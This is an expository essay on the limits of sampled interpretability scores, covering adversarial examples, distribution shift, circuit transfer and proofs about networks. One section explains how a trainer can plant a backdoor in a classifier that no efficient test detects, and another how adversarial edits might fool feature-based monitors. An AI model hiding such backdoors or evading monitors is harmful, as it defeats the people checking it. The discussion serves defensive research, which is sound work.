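The points at distance 1 from the origin form a circle in two dimensions and a sphere in three. In n dimensions, the squares of such a point's coordinates add up to 1, so a typical coordinate is about 1/√n in size, or about 0.045 in 500 dimensions.

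Now suppose a classifier is wrong exactly when the first coordinate is above some threshold. For the errors to make up 1 percent of the sphere, the threshold has to be about

2.33 / √500 ≈ 0.10

because a normally distributed quantity exceeds its mean by 2.33 standard deviations 1 percent of the time. Most points have a first coordinate near 0, so moving them by about 0.10 is enough to reach an error. On an ordinary three-dimensional sphere, the threshold would be 0.98, and a point with a first coordinate of 0 would have to move by 1.27.

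An error set of this shape, called a cap, is the best case for the defender, because any other set that covers the same share of the sphere is at least as close to the average point. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, use this fact to prove that the average distance to the nearest error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n if the error rate stays the same. The result depends only on how much of the sphere the errors cover, so it holds for any classifier, and it also applies when the errors are the base inputs on which a particular swap fails.

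Lowering the error rate helps little. With 500 dimensions, cutting it from 1 percent to one in ten million raises the largest possible average distance only from about 0.10 to 0.23.

Gilmer and colleagues trained a network to tell two spheres apart, one with radius 1 and the other with radius 1.3. They tested it on 20 million random points and found no errors. They then started from random points on the inner sphere and used gradients to search for errors while staying on the sphere. The average distance to the nearest error they found was 0.18.

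The rule of three puts the error rate on the inner sphere below about three in ten million, since half the test points came from there. That limit is correct, but an attacker could still find an error near a typical point.

When the researchers repeated the training with fewer than 100 dimensions, their search found no errors. They note that this doesn't prove there were none, because finding the nearest error is computationally very hard in general. Another search method might still find errors, just as a model with no failures on a sample from one distribution might fail on inputs from another.

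Another experiment continued training a network that made no errors. Its average loss, the quantity that training minimises, kept falling, but after 1,000 steps errors could be found again. Distributed alignment search also optimises an average, so improving an alignment's score could make its worst cases worse.

### From random noise to small changes

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, make a similar argument about images. They take an image that the classifier gets right and add random noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value. If a share μ of the noisy versions are errors and the boundary between right and wrong answers is flat, the distance from the original image to the nearest error is

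d = −σ × Φ⁻¹(μ)

Here Φ⁻¹(μ) is the value below which a standard normal variable falls with probability μ. For 1 percent it is −2.33.

With σ = 0.1, the nearest error is therefore about 0.23 away. The formula doesn't contain the number of dimensions, but the size of the noise depends on it. Adding the noise to a small colour image with 3,072 values moves it by about 0.1 × √3,072 ≈ 5.54. If random changes of that size cause errors 1 percent of the time, someone who knows the right direction can cause an error with a change less than one-twentieth as large.

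The formula was roughly right for most test images, even though neural networks don't have flat boundaries. In one example, it predicted an error at a distance of 0.081 and the researchers found one at 0.159. In another, it predicted 0.246 and they found one at 0.189. Networks trained on adversarial examples departed from the formula the most, with errors farther away than it predicted.

Ford and colleagues also give a result that assumes nothing about the boundary. For any classifier with an error rate of at least 1 percent in this noise, half of the noisy images are within 0.23 of an error. This result applies to images that already contain noise and doesn't show how close the clean original is to an error.

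### How far this applies to real data

The sphere argument assumes that inputs spread evenly in every direction, which real images don't do. Pictures of handwritten digits, for instance, vary a lot in a few directions and very little in most others. For a standard set of these pictures, Gilmer and colleagues constructed an error set that contains 1 percent of the data and is an average distance of 6.59 from the pictures. An ordinary network they trained had an error rate of 0.7 percent, but the average distance to its errors was only 1.3. Geometry alone therefore doesn't explain why this network's errors are so close.

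This means defenders may be able to push errors farther away without lowering the error rate. Training on adversarial examples has already done so to some extent.

*Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) extends the geometric argument from spheres to images with pixel values between 0 and 1. The argument still requires each class of images to take up enough of the space, and it's hard to know whether real classes do.

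Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, offer a different explanation. They suppose that real data lie on a surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. A network can classify points on the surface well and still misclassify points just off it, and an attacker has many directions in which to leave the surface. If they're right, we learn even less from the average, because errors off the surface have zero probability under the sampling distribution. The sphere experiment shows that errors can also lie on the surface itself, at least for artificial data.

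A more recent account, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), treats the sphere result as a warning about geometry and questions whether it alone explains practical adversarial examples. That seems right to us. The argument shows that a low error rate and nearby errors can occur together, and that on the sphere they do. It doesn't show that a particular language model has a failure near every sentence. Text also has no obvious equivalent of a tiny change to every pixel, since the smallest edit replaces or removes a whole character or token.

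### Altered behaviour that no efficient test detects

An attacker who trains the network has much more power than one who only chooses inputs. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays another company to train a classifier for loan applications. The bank tests the classifier on its own data and finds it accurate. But the company holds a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing a few details.

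They prove two versions of this result. In the first, the bank can run the classifier but can't look inside it. Anyone can then alter any classifier so that no efficient test finds even one input on which the altered and original versions differ. A test is efficient if its running time doesn't explode as the problem grows. The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist, an assumption that much of everyday computer security also relies on.

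That version doesn't cover interchange interventions, which need access to internal values. In the second version, the bank has the complete network and the training data, and still can't tell whether the network has a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues prove this for two fairly simple training methods. They assume that two problems have no efficient solution, one about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) and one about finding a hidden clique in a random graph. They leave open whether other popular training methods also allow such backdoors.

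Where the second version applies, it limits what any sampled score can reveal. If clean networks usually had an IIA of 99 percent and altered networks 97 percent, measuring the IIA would be an efficient way to detect the alteration, which the theorem rules out. The scores must therefore be practically the same, whatever sampling distribution or alignment the researcher uses. A high-level model could match the altered network on every sampled swap and still be wrong whenever someone uses the key.

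The same reasoning applies to proofs. Suppose an efficient procedure examines a finished network and tries to prove that small changes to the input never alter its answers. If the procedure is sound, it must not accept the altered network, for which the claim is false. Since it can't distinguish the altered network from clean networks produced by the same training method, it must almost always fail on the clean ones too, even if the claim is true of them.

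The bank could check the training instead of the finished network by having the company prove that it ran the agreed training method correctly, using random numbers that it didn't choose. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that such a proof takes considerably more computation than the training itself. This approach also works only if the bank already knows which training method it wants, which it probably doesn't if it is paying for the company's expertise.

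When we have reason to distrust a network's trainer, a good score on as many samples as we can test can't rule out hidden behaviour. This doesn't mean that an honestly trained network contains hidden behaviour.

### When smoothness is enough

An average can support a claim about every input if we know something more about the two models, such as a limit on how quickly their outputs can diverge as the input changes.

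Suppose a network takes d numbers between 0 and 1, and we want its output to stay within 0.5 of the high-level model's. Suppose also that changing each input by at most t changes the gap between the two outputs by at most 3t. This limit is called a Lipschitz bound, with a constant of 3.

We can divide each input's range into ten intervals, which gives 10^d cells, and test the centre of every cell. No input is more than 0.05 from a centre in any coordinate. If the gap is at most 0.35 at every centre, then everywhere else it is at most

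0.35 + 3 × 0.05 = 0.5

This is a universal claim, and we established it with a finite number of tests. In general, if the constant is L, the gap at the centres is at most a and we can tolerate a gap of b, every input must be within r = (b − a)/L of a test point. Covering the whole range then takes about

(1 / (2r))^d

tests. With two inputs, our example needs 100. With ten it needs 10 billion, and with the 3,072 values of a small colour image it needs 10^3,072. Doubling L multiplies the number by 2^d. For interchange interventions the exponent is 2d, because the base and the source can both vary.

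Given smoothness, a low enough failure rate also limits the gap at every input. If the gap is 0.8 or more at some input, it must be at least 0.5 at every input within 0.1, since it can fall by only 0.3 over that distance. Even in a corner of the range, these inputs fill a cube with sides of 0.1, so with d input variables they make up at least 0.1^d of all inputs, if inputs are spread evenly. With two variables, an agreement rate above 99 percent means the gap reaches 0.5 on fewer than 1 percent of inputs, so it can't reach 0.8 on any. With ten variables, the failure rate would have to be below one in 10 billion.

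In a high-dimensional space, a random sample covers very little of the range. When Gilmer and colleagues drew 10,000 random points from their inner sphere, the closest two were 1.25 apart. The distance from a typical point to the errors they found was much smaller.

The limit on smoothness also has to hold everywhere. *Reasoning About Programs in Statistically Modeled First-Order Environments* (Mangal, 2020) proposes a weaker property for neural networks, which requires only that a randomly drawn pair of inputs is likely to obey the limit. This is sensible for ordinary use, because it doesn't reject a network for behaving badly on inputs that rarely occur. But an attacker can choose exactly those inputs, so a property that is itself an average can't rule out adversarial failures.

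It's hard even to define a small change to a text. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) studies a tool that rewrites a network's internal state as a list of features, each of which is supposed to stand for a concept. The paper tests whether this correspondence survives when an adversary edits the input. It measures the size of an edit by the number of tokens changed, on the grounds that small edits usually shift the meaning only slightly. That is a reasonable basis for an experiment, but adding the single word "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning. If a monitor relied on these features, its results on a sample would cover untested inputs only if there were a limit on the effect of an edit that held for every edit.

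### Correcting a program that is sometimes wrong

Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld showed in 1990 that for some functions with algebraic structure, a program that is right on most inputs can be used to compute the correct answer on every input, with as small a chance of error as we like. Smoothness can't provide this guarantee in high dimensions.

Suppose a program should compute f(x) = 7x and keep only the last three digits, for x from 0 to 999. It is right on at least 7/8 of inputs, but it returns 0 for x = 123, where the correct answer is 861. To get the right answer without knowing where the faults are, we pick a random y from 0 to 999 and run the program on y and on x − y, adding 1000 if x − y is negative. We then add the two results and keep the last three digits. With y = 400, the second input is 723. The program returns 800 and 61, and the sum is 861.

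This works because f is linear, so f(y) + f(x − y) = f(x). Whatever x is, y and x − y are each equally likely to be any number from 0 to 999. Each call is therefore wrong with probability at most 1/8, and both are right at least 3/4 of the time. If we repeat this 100 times and take the most common answer, the chance of a mistake is below one in 250,000. Rubinfeld and Rawangwong (2026) give the general proof in *Randomness and Computation*.

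An attacker can still choose x but not y. The inputs we actually give the program are random, so the average over random inputs now applies to every x.

The same idea works for multiplication. *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs* (Warmbrand, 2003) explains how to split each factor into two random parts and add the four resulting products. If each product is wrong at most 1/16 of the time, all four are right at least 3/4 of the time.

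We can also test whether an unknown program is close to linear by checking on random inputs whether P(x) + P(y) = P(x + y). If the equation fails less than 2/9 of the time, the program agrees with some linear function on all but that share of inputs. This guarantee doesn't hold at 2/9, because one function fails exactly that often although no linear function matches it on more than a third of its inputs. A program that passes may also be close to a different linear function from the one we wanted, so Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld add a second test for that.

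We get a corrected program, but anyone who runs the original directly on 123 will still get the wrong answer, 0.

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) uses this approach to remove hidden behaviour from a trained model without having to detect it. The user needs to know only that the model is accurate on average, but the correct answers must be close to a function with the right structure, such as a linear function or a polynomial. The paper contrasts this with a common defence that adds small random changes to the input and takes a vote among the model's outputs. An attacker can defeat that defence by corrupting the model's outputs on all inputs near a chosen one, which barely changes average accuracy.

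They describe their results as preliminary evidence that the approach could work for real models. Nobody has shown that the correct continuation of a sentence has this kind of structure. A researcher who already has a complete high-level model gains little by correcting the network, because they could run the high-level model instead. Self-correction is more useful when people know that the right answers follow, say, a linear rule, but don't know which one.

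## When the input distribution changes

The mix of inputs a network receives can change even when nobody is attacking it, for example when a hospital opens a maternity ward or a company starts selling in another country. Suppose we know the IIA under the sampling distribution P and want to find how far it could fall under a new distribution Q.

### When some inputs become more common

Suppose no input becomes more than w times as likely. If we draw the base b and the source s independently, the probability of a pair is the product of two probabilities, so it can grow by a factor of at most w²:

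Q(b) × Q(s) ≤ w × P(b) × w × P(s) = w² × P(b) × P(s)

Adding this up over all the pairs that fail gives

failure rate under Q ≤ w² × ε

| Largest increase (w) | Highest possible failure rate at 99% IIA | At 95% IIA |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2.25% | 11.25% |
| 2 | 4% | 20% |
| 5 | 25% | no bound |
| 10 | no bound | no bound |

The worst case is when a swap fails only if both inputs belong to the group that grows, as with the network that confuses rare names only with each other. If a tenth of inputs contain a rare name, 1 percent of pairs fail. If rare names become twice as common, the failure rate rises to 4 percent (0.2²), and if they become five times as common, it rises to 25 percent. If failures depended only on the base, doubling the share of bad bases would raise the rate from 1 percent to 2 percent.

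The exponent is the number of inputs in each intervention. If a researcher swaps two variables at once, each from its own source, the intervention has three inputs and the bound becomes w³ε. With w = 2 and an IIA of 99 percent, the bound is 8 percent.

The bound also depends on the true failure rate ε, which the sample only estimates. With 10 failures in 1,000 independent pairs, the upper limit on ε was 1.83 percent, so at w = 2 the failure rate under Q could be as high as 7.3 percent.

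For whole texts, w can be very large. If a text consists of 100 independently chosen words and some words become 10 percent more likely, a text made up only of those words becomes 1.1^100, or about 13,800, times as likely. The bound is then useless, even though a reader might hardly notice the change in vocabulary.

### When new inputs appear

If Q produces even one input that P never does, no finite w is large enough. If such inputs are uncommon, we can still get a bound from the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q assign to the same set of inputs.

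If the distance is 0.05, we can match draws from P with draws from Q so that they are the same input 95 percent of the time. The base and the source are then both the same in 0.95² = 90.25 percent of pairs. In the other 9.75 percent, at least one input differs, and we have to assume that the swap fails. With an IIA of 99 percent under P, the failure rate under Q is therefore at most

1% + 9.75% = 10.75%

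This can happen if a new kind of input replaces 5 percent of the old ones, every swap involving a new input fails, and the replaced inputs never caused a failure. The old failures all remain, and the new inputs raise the failure rate by 9.75 percentage points.

Raising IIA under P from 95 percent to 100 percent lowers the bound only from 14.75 percent to 9.75 percent.

The two bounds are useful for different changes. If one input goes from one in a million to ten in a million, w is 10, but the total variation distance is tiny. The bounds can also be combined. Suppose 1 percent of inputs are new and the others become at most twice as likely. Then about 2 percent of pairs contain a new input and at most 4 percent are old pairs that fail, so at most about 6 percent of pairs fail in total. If every input is new, as when all the users switch to another language, neither bound limits the failure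 rate.

### What could improve on the worst case

These bounds assume that the change favours exactly the pairs that fail. A researcher who knows where the failures are can often do much better. Suppose they measure the failure rate separately for common and rare names:

| Names in the pair | Failure rate | Share of pairs if 10% of names are rare | If 20% are rare | If 50% are rare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
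| Both common | 0.5% | 81% | 64% | 25% |
| One rare | 3% | 18% | 32% | 50% |
| Both rare | 5.5% | 1% | 4% | 25% |
| Overall failure rate | | 1% | 1.5% | 3% |

The general bounds for these two changes were 4 percent and 25 percent. But a random sample of 1,000 pairs would contain only about ten with two rare names, so the researcher should sample such pairs separately.

*Entropic Projection Alignment* (2026) says that reweighting old data can work for this kind of change, in which a known subgroup becomes more or less common. Its method reweights the old data so that chosen averages match those in the new data. Under suitable conditions, this removes the discrepancy completely.

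Reweighting can't correct for a difference that nobody recorded. For example, the new users with rare names might also write longer questions, and the network might fail on long questions. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026), in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, argue that established corrections handle only the observable part of a shift in text. Their method bounds worst-case performance, given an assumption about how strong the unobserved part is. In their experiments, using these bounds also gave better performance on shifted data than standard adjustments did.

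Evidence about the mechanism could help even more. Suppose we knew that the success of a swap depended only on whether each question was about a child or an adult. Then w would be the largest factor by which the share of either kind of question grew. Changes in wording alone would not affect the bound, even if they made a particular text 13,800 times as likely as before.

But such knowledge is hard to get. If all the questions in a sample have similar wording, we can't tell from that sample whether wording matters. Researchers have to vary the wording and check whether the explanation still works.

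### Testing an alignment on changed prompts

In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) fitted alignments on one set of prompts and tested them on others. They used Alpaca, an early instruction-following model that is small by current standards. They gave it a price and asked it to say yes only if the price was within a given range. Their high-level model checks separately whether the price is above the lower limit and whether it is below the upper one. A simpler version has a variable only for the lower limit.

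| Change to the prompts | IIA before | IIA after | Alpaca's own accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A different price range | 94% | 95% | 95% |
| Unrelated text before the instruction | 86% | 83% | 84% |
| "True" and "False" instead of "yes" and "no" | 86% | 83% | 84% |
| Only prompts that Alpaca answers wrongly | 86% | 71% | 0% |

The first row uses the simpler high-level model. The paper's text reports drops of 2 percent for the unrelated text and 1 percent for the new answer words, but its table shows a drop of three points for each.

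The alignments transferred well, though neither bound implied that they would, because the prompts used for fitting did not include the new instructions. However, each figure is the highest IIA at any of the tested layers and positions, so the best location could have moved between tests. It probably didn't move much, since the scores at different locations followed nearly the same pattern as before. The main exception was the test with new answer words, where IIA fell in the last few layers at the end of the prompt, which makes sense if the network determines its output word there.

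The same tests also exposed a false positive. In a network with random weights, Wu and colleagues found alignments with an IIA of up to 69 percent, about the score from always giving the most common answer. On the changed prompts, IIA fell to 0 percent. As we saw earlier, flexible alignments can score highly on untrained networks even on held-out pairs. Changing the prompts is a more demanding test than drawing more pairs from the same distribution.

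### Circuits that fit one version of a task

Other explanations transfer less well. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, made 32 versions of four tasks by changing features such as sentence structure or the number of people mentioned. For each version, they searched for a circuit in up to three language models, then tested that circuit on other versions of the same task.

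The study measured faithfulness, which compares how strongly the circuit and the full network favor the right answer. A score of 1 means the circuit matches the network, and 0 means it does no better than with all its components disabled. Of 136 pairs of versions, 43 had circuits that transferred in both directions, 86 in only one, and 7 in neither. The study counted any loss larger than its estimate of sampling noise as a failure, so some of the failures may be small.

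One task lists objects in boxes and then asks what is in a particular box. Researchers used questions about the first object to find a circuit in the model Qwen2.5-7B. The circuit's faithfulness was 0.93 on such questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth object. These figures aren't IIA scores, but they show how much an apparently minor change in the input can matter. An explanation tested only on questions about the first object would look much more general than it is.

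Testing on a mixture of tasks doesn't necessarily reveal that the model uses a different mechanism for each. When Rai and colleagues combined the box task with addition, they found one circuit with a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. A circuit found with addition alone scored −0.17 on boxes. The circuit from the mixture contained parts of both mechanisms, but its good scores didn't show this.

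Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, offer a guarantee against changes in the dataset used to find a circuit. They run the search many times, each time deleting examples at random, and certify a component only if nearly all the runs agree on whether to include it. If each example has a probability p of deletion and the agreement has to exceed a share τ, the decision stays the same after any r edits to the dataset, where r is

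log(1.5 − τ) / log(p)

rounded down. With p = 0.9 and τ = 0.95, r is 5, so adding, removing or replacing up to five examples can't change the decision about a certified component. Raising p to 0.99 increases r to 59, but each search then uses only about 1 percent of the examples.

Replacing five examples in a dataset of 1,000 is a very small shift, with a total variation distance of at most 0.005. The guarantee also covers only which components belong to the circuit, not how well the circuit works on new inputs. Anani and colleagues tested that separately and found that their circuits were up to 56 percent more accurate than uncertified ones on shifted image datasets. This suggests that components which stay in the circuit after small edits to the dataset are more likely to work on shifted data.

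Another approach would predict performance from the network's weights alone. *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?* (2026) proves that a classifier with perfect accuracy on shifted data must, in the limit, keep its circuits for each class intact across the old and new data. Predicting accuracy requires the converse, that a network with intact circuits will be accurate. The paper ranks networks by circuit similarity, which is a reasonable test of the converse but does not give a worst-case bound.

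### Using the mechanism to predict errors

We can check whether an explanation still holds on each new input. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tried this with Llama-3-8B-Instruct in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. They changed the prompts in ten ways that shouldn't affect the right answer.

| Task | Change | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
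|---|---|---|---|
| Prices within a range | Currency format | 96% | 91% |
| | Typing errors | 96% | 80% |
| Completing a sentence with the right name | Language of the names | 98% | 83% |
| | Rephrased sentences | 98% | 71% |
| RAVEL, recalling facts | Language | 90% | 86% |
| | Different example answers in the prompt | 90% | 78% |
| MMLU, multiple-choice exam questions | Symbols for the options | 65% | 60% |
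| | Distracting text | 65% | 55% |
| UnlearnHP, following an instruction | Longer prompts | 97% | 96% |
| | Rephrased prompts | 97% | 92% |

These are drops in the network's ordinary accuracy, not in IIA. They are larger than we should expect from random changes, because Huang and colleagues deliberately chose changes that made the network worse.

They then tried to predict which answers would be wrong. They located a high-level variable with distributed alignment search, which they report had the best results for locating such variables on the benchmarks RAVEL, CausalGym and the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. For each new prompt, they copied the variable's value into several prompts that the network had answered correctly. If those runs gave the answers that the high-level model predicts from the copied value, the network had probably computed the variable correctly for the new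 prompt. They call this method counterfactual simulation.

Each method's score is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5. On the price task with ordinary prompts, a probe on the last internal state of the prompt scored 0.955 and counterfactual simulation scored 0.907. When the currency format changed, the probe fell to 0.627, while counterfactual simulation fell only to 0.856. Counterfactual simulation scored highest on eight of the ten changes. On longer prompts for UnlearnHP, it scored 0.860, below the 0.931 for the network's own confidence.

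Alignments with a higher IIA generally gave better predictions, but the relationship disappeared as IIA approached 100 percent. Some variables in early layers had a high IIA and were still poor predictors. Huang and colleagues suggest that the network computes these variables easily whether or not its final answer is right. The difference between an IIA of 95 and 99 percent may therefore be little help in deciding which new answers to trust.

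Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, applied these methods to two newer models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b. Each model wrote programs in Python, C++ and Java, then judged whether they were correct. The researchers trained the methods on programs in one language to predict when the model's judgement was right, then tested them on programs in another.

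For Qwen3-Coder, a probe on the whole internal state fell from 0.76 to 0.67 on the same scale, and a probe on only the located variable fell from 0.76 to 0.73. On average, the second probe beat the best method that didn't use the variable by 0.04. For gpt-oss, the methods based on a located variable were not significantly better than the others.

Transfer between benchmarks was harder. When the researchers trained the methods on programming puzzles and tested them on practical tasks with software libraries, every trained method scored between 0.45 and 0.49 for Qwen3-Coder, slightly worse than guessing. In the opposite direction, the methods that used the located variable scored 0.68 and 0.70, about the same as the model's own confidence.

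The gpt-oss result shows most clearly that a high IIA doesn't ensure that probes will work on new inputs. In three of the layers, alignments had an IIA of 91 to 95 percent, but probes on them scored only 0.52 to 0.58 after a change of language, no better than probes on random parts of the internal state. In Qwen3-Coder, alignments with an IIA of 95 percent remained useful, so IIA couldn't distinguish the two cases. Campos and colleagues explain that a high IIA shows that a part of the network controls its judgement, not that the judgement is right. Someone who wants to predict errors on new inputs should directly measure how well the probes predict them.

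### Abstractions for a range of environments

In the work described so far, researchers fitted an explanation to one distribution, then either hoped it would hold on others or tested whether it did. *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* builds possible distribution shifts into the fitting by training against an adversary that perturbs the models' random noise. The paper calls the distribution of this noise the environment. In a simulation of lung cancer, for instance, a different environment could represent a different population of patients.

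An exact abstraction in this setting needs to be consistent in only one environment, while a uniform abstraction, which Beckers and Halpern introduced, must be consistent in all of them. Nobody can collect data from every possible environment. As a compromise, the paper proposes an abstraction that is consistent in every environment within a chosen distance of the observed one.

It uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far we'd have to move probability to turn one distribution into another. This helps with new inputs that are close to the old ones. If every measurement rises by 0.01, all the values may be new, so the total variation distance can be 1, but the Wasserstein distance is 0.01.

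The method looks for a linear map T from the detailed model to the high-level one that minimises the error in the worst of these environments:

minimise over T: the maximum, over environments within distance r, of the average error over interventions

To solve this, the method alternates between letting the adversary shift the noise to increase the error and adjusting T to reduce it. The inner part takes the worst case over environments but still averages over interventions, so a rare intervention can have a large error without affecting the result much.

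The paper also proves an upper limit on the worst-case error. Let z be the mismatch between the two models for one intervention with no shift, and let a and b be the largest allowed shifts in the detailed and high-level models. If T can stretch a shift by a factor of at most t, the squared error is at most

(b + z + t × a)²

averaged over the interventions. With z = 3, a = b = 1 and t = 2, this is 36, compared with 9 without a shift. The limit is possible because a small shift in the noise changes the error only a little. In an interchange intervention, a tiny change can turn a match into a failure, so the result doesn't carry over to IIA without a further assumption, such as the smoothness we used for adversarial inputs.

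Someone still has to choose the distance r. Another theorem gives a value that is likely to be large enough to include the true environment behind the data. This value accounts for sampling error, but not for future changes in the environment. It also shrinks slowly with more data. With six variables, halving it takes about 64 times as many samples.

The researchers tested the method by adding noise to the data. The table gives average errors with the most noise, for battery manufacturing measurements and coloured pictures of handwritten digits.

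| Method | Battery data | Coloured digits |
|---|---|---|
| Best method without robust training | 320 | 471 |
| Robust method, distance set by the theorem | 297 | 215 |
| Robust method, best distance in hindsight | 268 | 48 |

The gain on the digits is large, but the gain on the battery data is small compared with the standard deviations, which are around 150. The last row overstates the results to expect in practice, because the researchers picked the distance that gave the best result in each setting.

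Robust training can also do worse than ordinary training. In the linear simulations, it did slightly worse when there was little or no contamination. When the researchers made the equations of the lung cancer model nonlinear after training, the robust method had an error of 500 with the theorem's distance and 327 with the best distance, compared with 339 for ordinary training.

The method is limited to linear maps between models. It also assumes that we know, or can accurately estimate, which variables cause which and which detailed intervention corresponds to which high-level one. This is reasonable for a simulation with six variables, but in a language model these relationships are a large part of what researchers are trying to find out.

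### Shifts within and outside a precondition

A refinement proof doesn't depend on the input distribution. If we've proved the string program correct for every legal string, users will still get the right answers even if they start adding letters twice in every session. We don't need to estimate w, and the proof covers untested inputs as long as they meet the precondition.

But a change in use can also break the precondition. Suppose the counter that stores its tens separately runs on a computer with 32-bit numbers, and the proof assumes the tens never exceed the largest such number. At 1,000 counts per second, the counter reaches that limit after about 497 days. The proof always applies if the owner restarts the machine every year, but it stops applying if a new owner leaves the machine running for two years, even though the program and each count are the same as before.

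The proof gives no information about inputs that violate the precondition, not even a rough failure rate. Removing "a" from the illegal string "abbc" happens to work, but removing "b" leaves another "b" behind. We would have to test such inputs to find out how often they cause failures, as we would for a neural network.

A proof that a program gives correct answers may not cover its speed. If users start storing much longer strings, a verified program can become too slow to be useful while still giving correct answers.

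A practical advantage of preconditions is that a program can often check them. For example, it can stop if a letter appears twice in a string. Some assumptions are harder to check, such as the seL4 proof's assumptions about hardware. But no program can detect from a single prompt that the overall mix of prompts has changed. It would have to collect many prompts and compare them with the test data, and by then people may already have relied on wrong answers.

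Developers can give a network something like a precondition by rejecting prompts of any kind that the test didn't include. If the filter works, it blocks the new inputs for which we have no bound. The remaining kinds of prompt can still become more or less common, so the developers would also have to monitor their frequencies and recalculate the failure rate when they change.

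## Proving agreement for neural networks

If we could prove that a network agrees with its high-level model on every permitted swap, that agreement would hold however the mix of inputs changed. Researchers have proved several claims about neural networks, but some are only about averages. Whether a claim is proved or supported by a sample is separate from whether it covers every case or only the average.

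| | Claim about the average | Claim about every case |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence from a sample | A network and its high-level model agree on 990 of 1,000 random pairs, so the IIA is probably between 98.2 and 99.5 percent. | A circuit is right on all 256 prompts tested, so the researcher concludes that it is always right. |
| Proof | A network finds the largest of four numbers on at least 95 percent of all 16.8 million inputs. | A network and its high-level model agree on all 6,561 swaps of one variable. |

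Testing a sample of inputs gives only weak evidence for a claim about every input. In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) looked for the circuit that a language model uses to choose between a square and a curly closing bracket. One circuit was right on all 256 prompts used to select it but wrong on nine of 256 new ones. Another, selected on 512 prompts, was wrong on one of 256 new ones. To rule out such errors from a sample, we would need a further assumption, such as the limit on smoothness we used for adversarial inputs.

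A proof about an average has no sampling error, but it leaves the problem of rare inputs where it was.

Researchers use "certified" for both statistical guarantees and mathematical proofs. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) treats IIA as a graded measure and proposes "anytime-valid" evaluation, which means the statistical guarantees hold no matter when the researcher stops sampling. Other researchers use "certified" for a mathematical proof about every point in a region.

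### Checking every case

The simplest proof is to have a computer try everything. Geiger and colleagues did this for their hand-built network with 81 inputs.

The same approach works for somewhat larger problems. Interpretability researchers often study networks that add two numbers from 0 to 112 and return the remainder after division by 113. Such a network has 113² = 12,769 inputs, which form about 163 million ordered pairs. At a million swaps per second, a computer could check them all in under three minutes. If we replace two variables at once, each with a value from its own source input, there are 2.1 trillion cases and the check takes 24 days.

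Language models have far too many possible inputs for exhaustive checking. GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens allows about 2.5 billion two-token prompts, and checking every pair of these prompts at the same speed would take around 200,000 years.

Researchers can instead specify a finite list of inputs and prove the claim for every input on it. Somani did this for a network the size of GPT-2 small, on the task of choosing between a single and a double closing quotation mark. A circuit with three connections makes the same choice as a short symbolic program on each of the 1,280 listed prompts. The whole verification took 67 seconds.

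Somani's network differs from an ordinary language model. Somani trained it with a simpler attention formula, removed the steps that rescale its internal values, and replaced an attention head with a small program that selects which words to read. In the original design, attention multiplies hundreds of unknown quantities together, which makes the formulas too hard for the verifier. Somani concludes that we have to build networks that we can verify.

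Comparing answers on 1,280 prompts needs no special tools. But Somani also proves that the circuit's answer stays the same if every number in its last internal state changes by up to 0.01, which can't be checked by listing cases. The lead of one quotation mark over the other is a weighted sum of those numbers plus a constant, so changes of up to r can reduce the lead by at most r times the sum of the weights' absolute values. If the lead is 3 and the absolute values add up to 200, the answer stays the same for changes below 3/200 = 0.015. The smallest such limit on any of the 1,280 prompts was 0.01515.

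Even this proof doesn't fully explain how the network chooses. Before installing any programs, Somani disabled the two attention heads that the programs were meant to replace. The network still chose correctly on 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts, so it has another way to reach the answer that the circuit leaves out. A solver also found that the claim fails on an input outside the list.

### Shorter proofs of average accuracy

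An explanation of how a network works can make a proof about it much shorter. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studies 151 small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, trained to return the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. There are 64⁴ possible inputs, or about 16.8 million, which is few enough to try them all. The networks' average accuracy is 99.92 percent.

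The networks find the answer by attending more to larger numbers and copying what they attend to. If one number is larger than another by 1, it gets about 3.4 times as much attention.

Each proof combines a program with a mathematical argument. The program computes a number from a network's weights, and the argument shows that, for any weights, this number can't exceed the network's true accuracy. Gross and colleagues measure the proof's length by how many operations the program carries out.

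The input (5, 9, 2, 7) shows how the explanation helps. Its largest number is 9, and its last is 7, which matters because the network gives its answer at the last position. The program instead examines simpler inputs that contain only 9, 7 and at most one of the other two numbers, and it uses the worst case for their order. Many inputs share the same simpler ones, and there are at most 64³ = 262,144 combinations of a largest, a last and one other number.

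| Proof | Operations | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | about 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Use the simpler inputs | about 34 million | 95.31% |
| Use more of the explanation | about 2 million | 70.2% |

The second proof is about four million times shorter than the first, and the accuracy it establishes is less than five percentage points lower. Making the proof 16 times shorter still lowers that accuracy by another 25 points. Some of the shortest proofs establish a true but useless lower bound of only 0.0003 percent.

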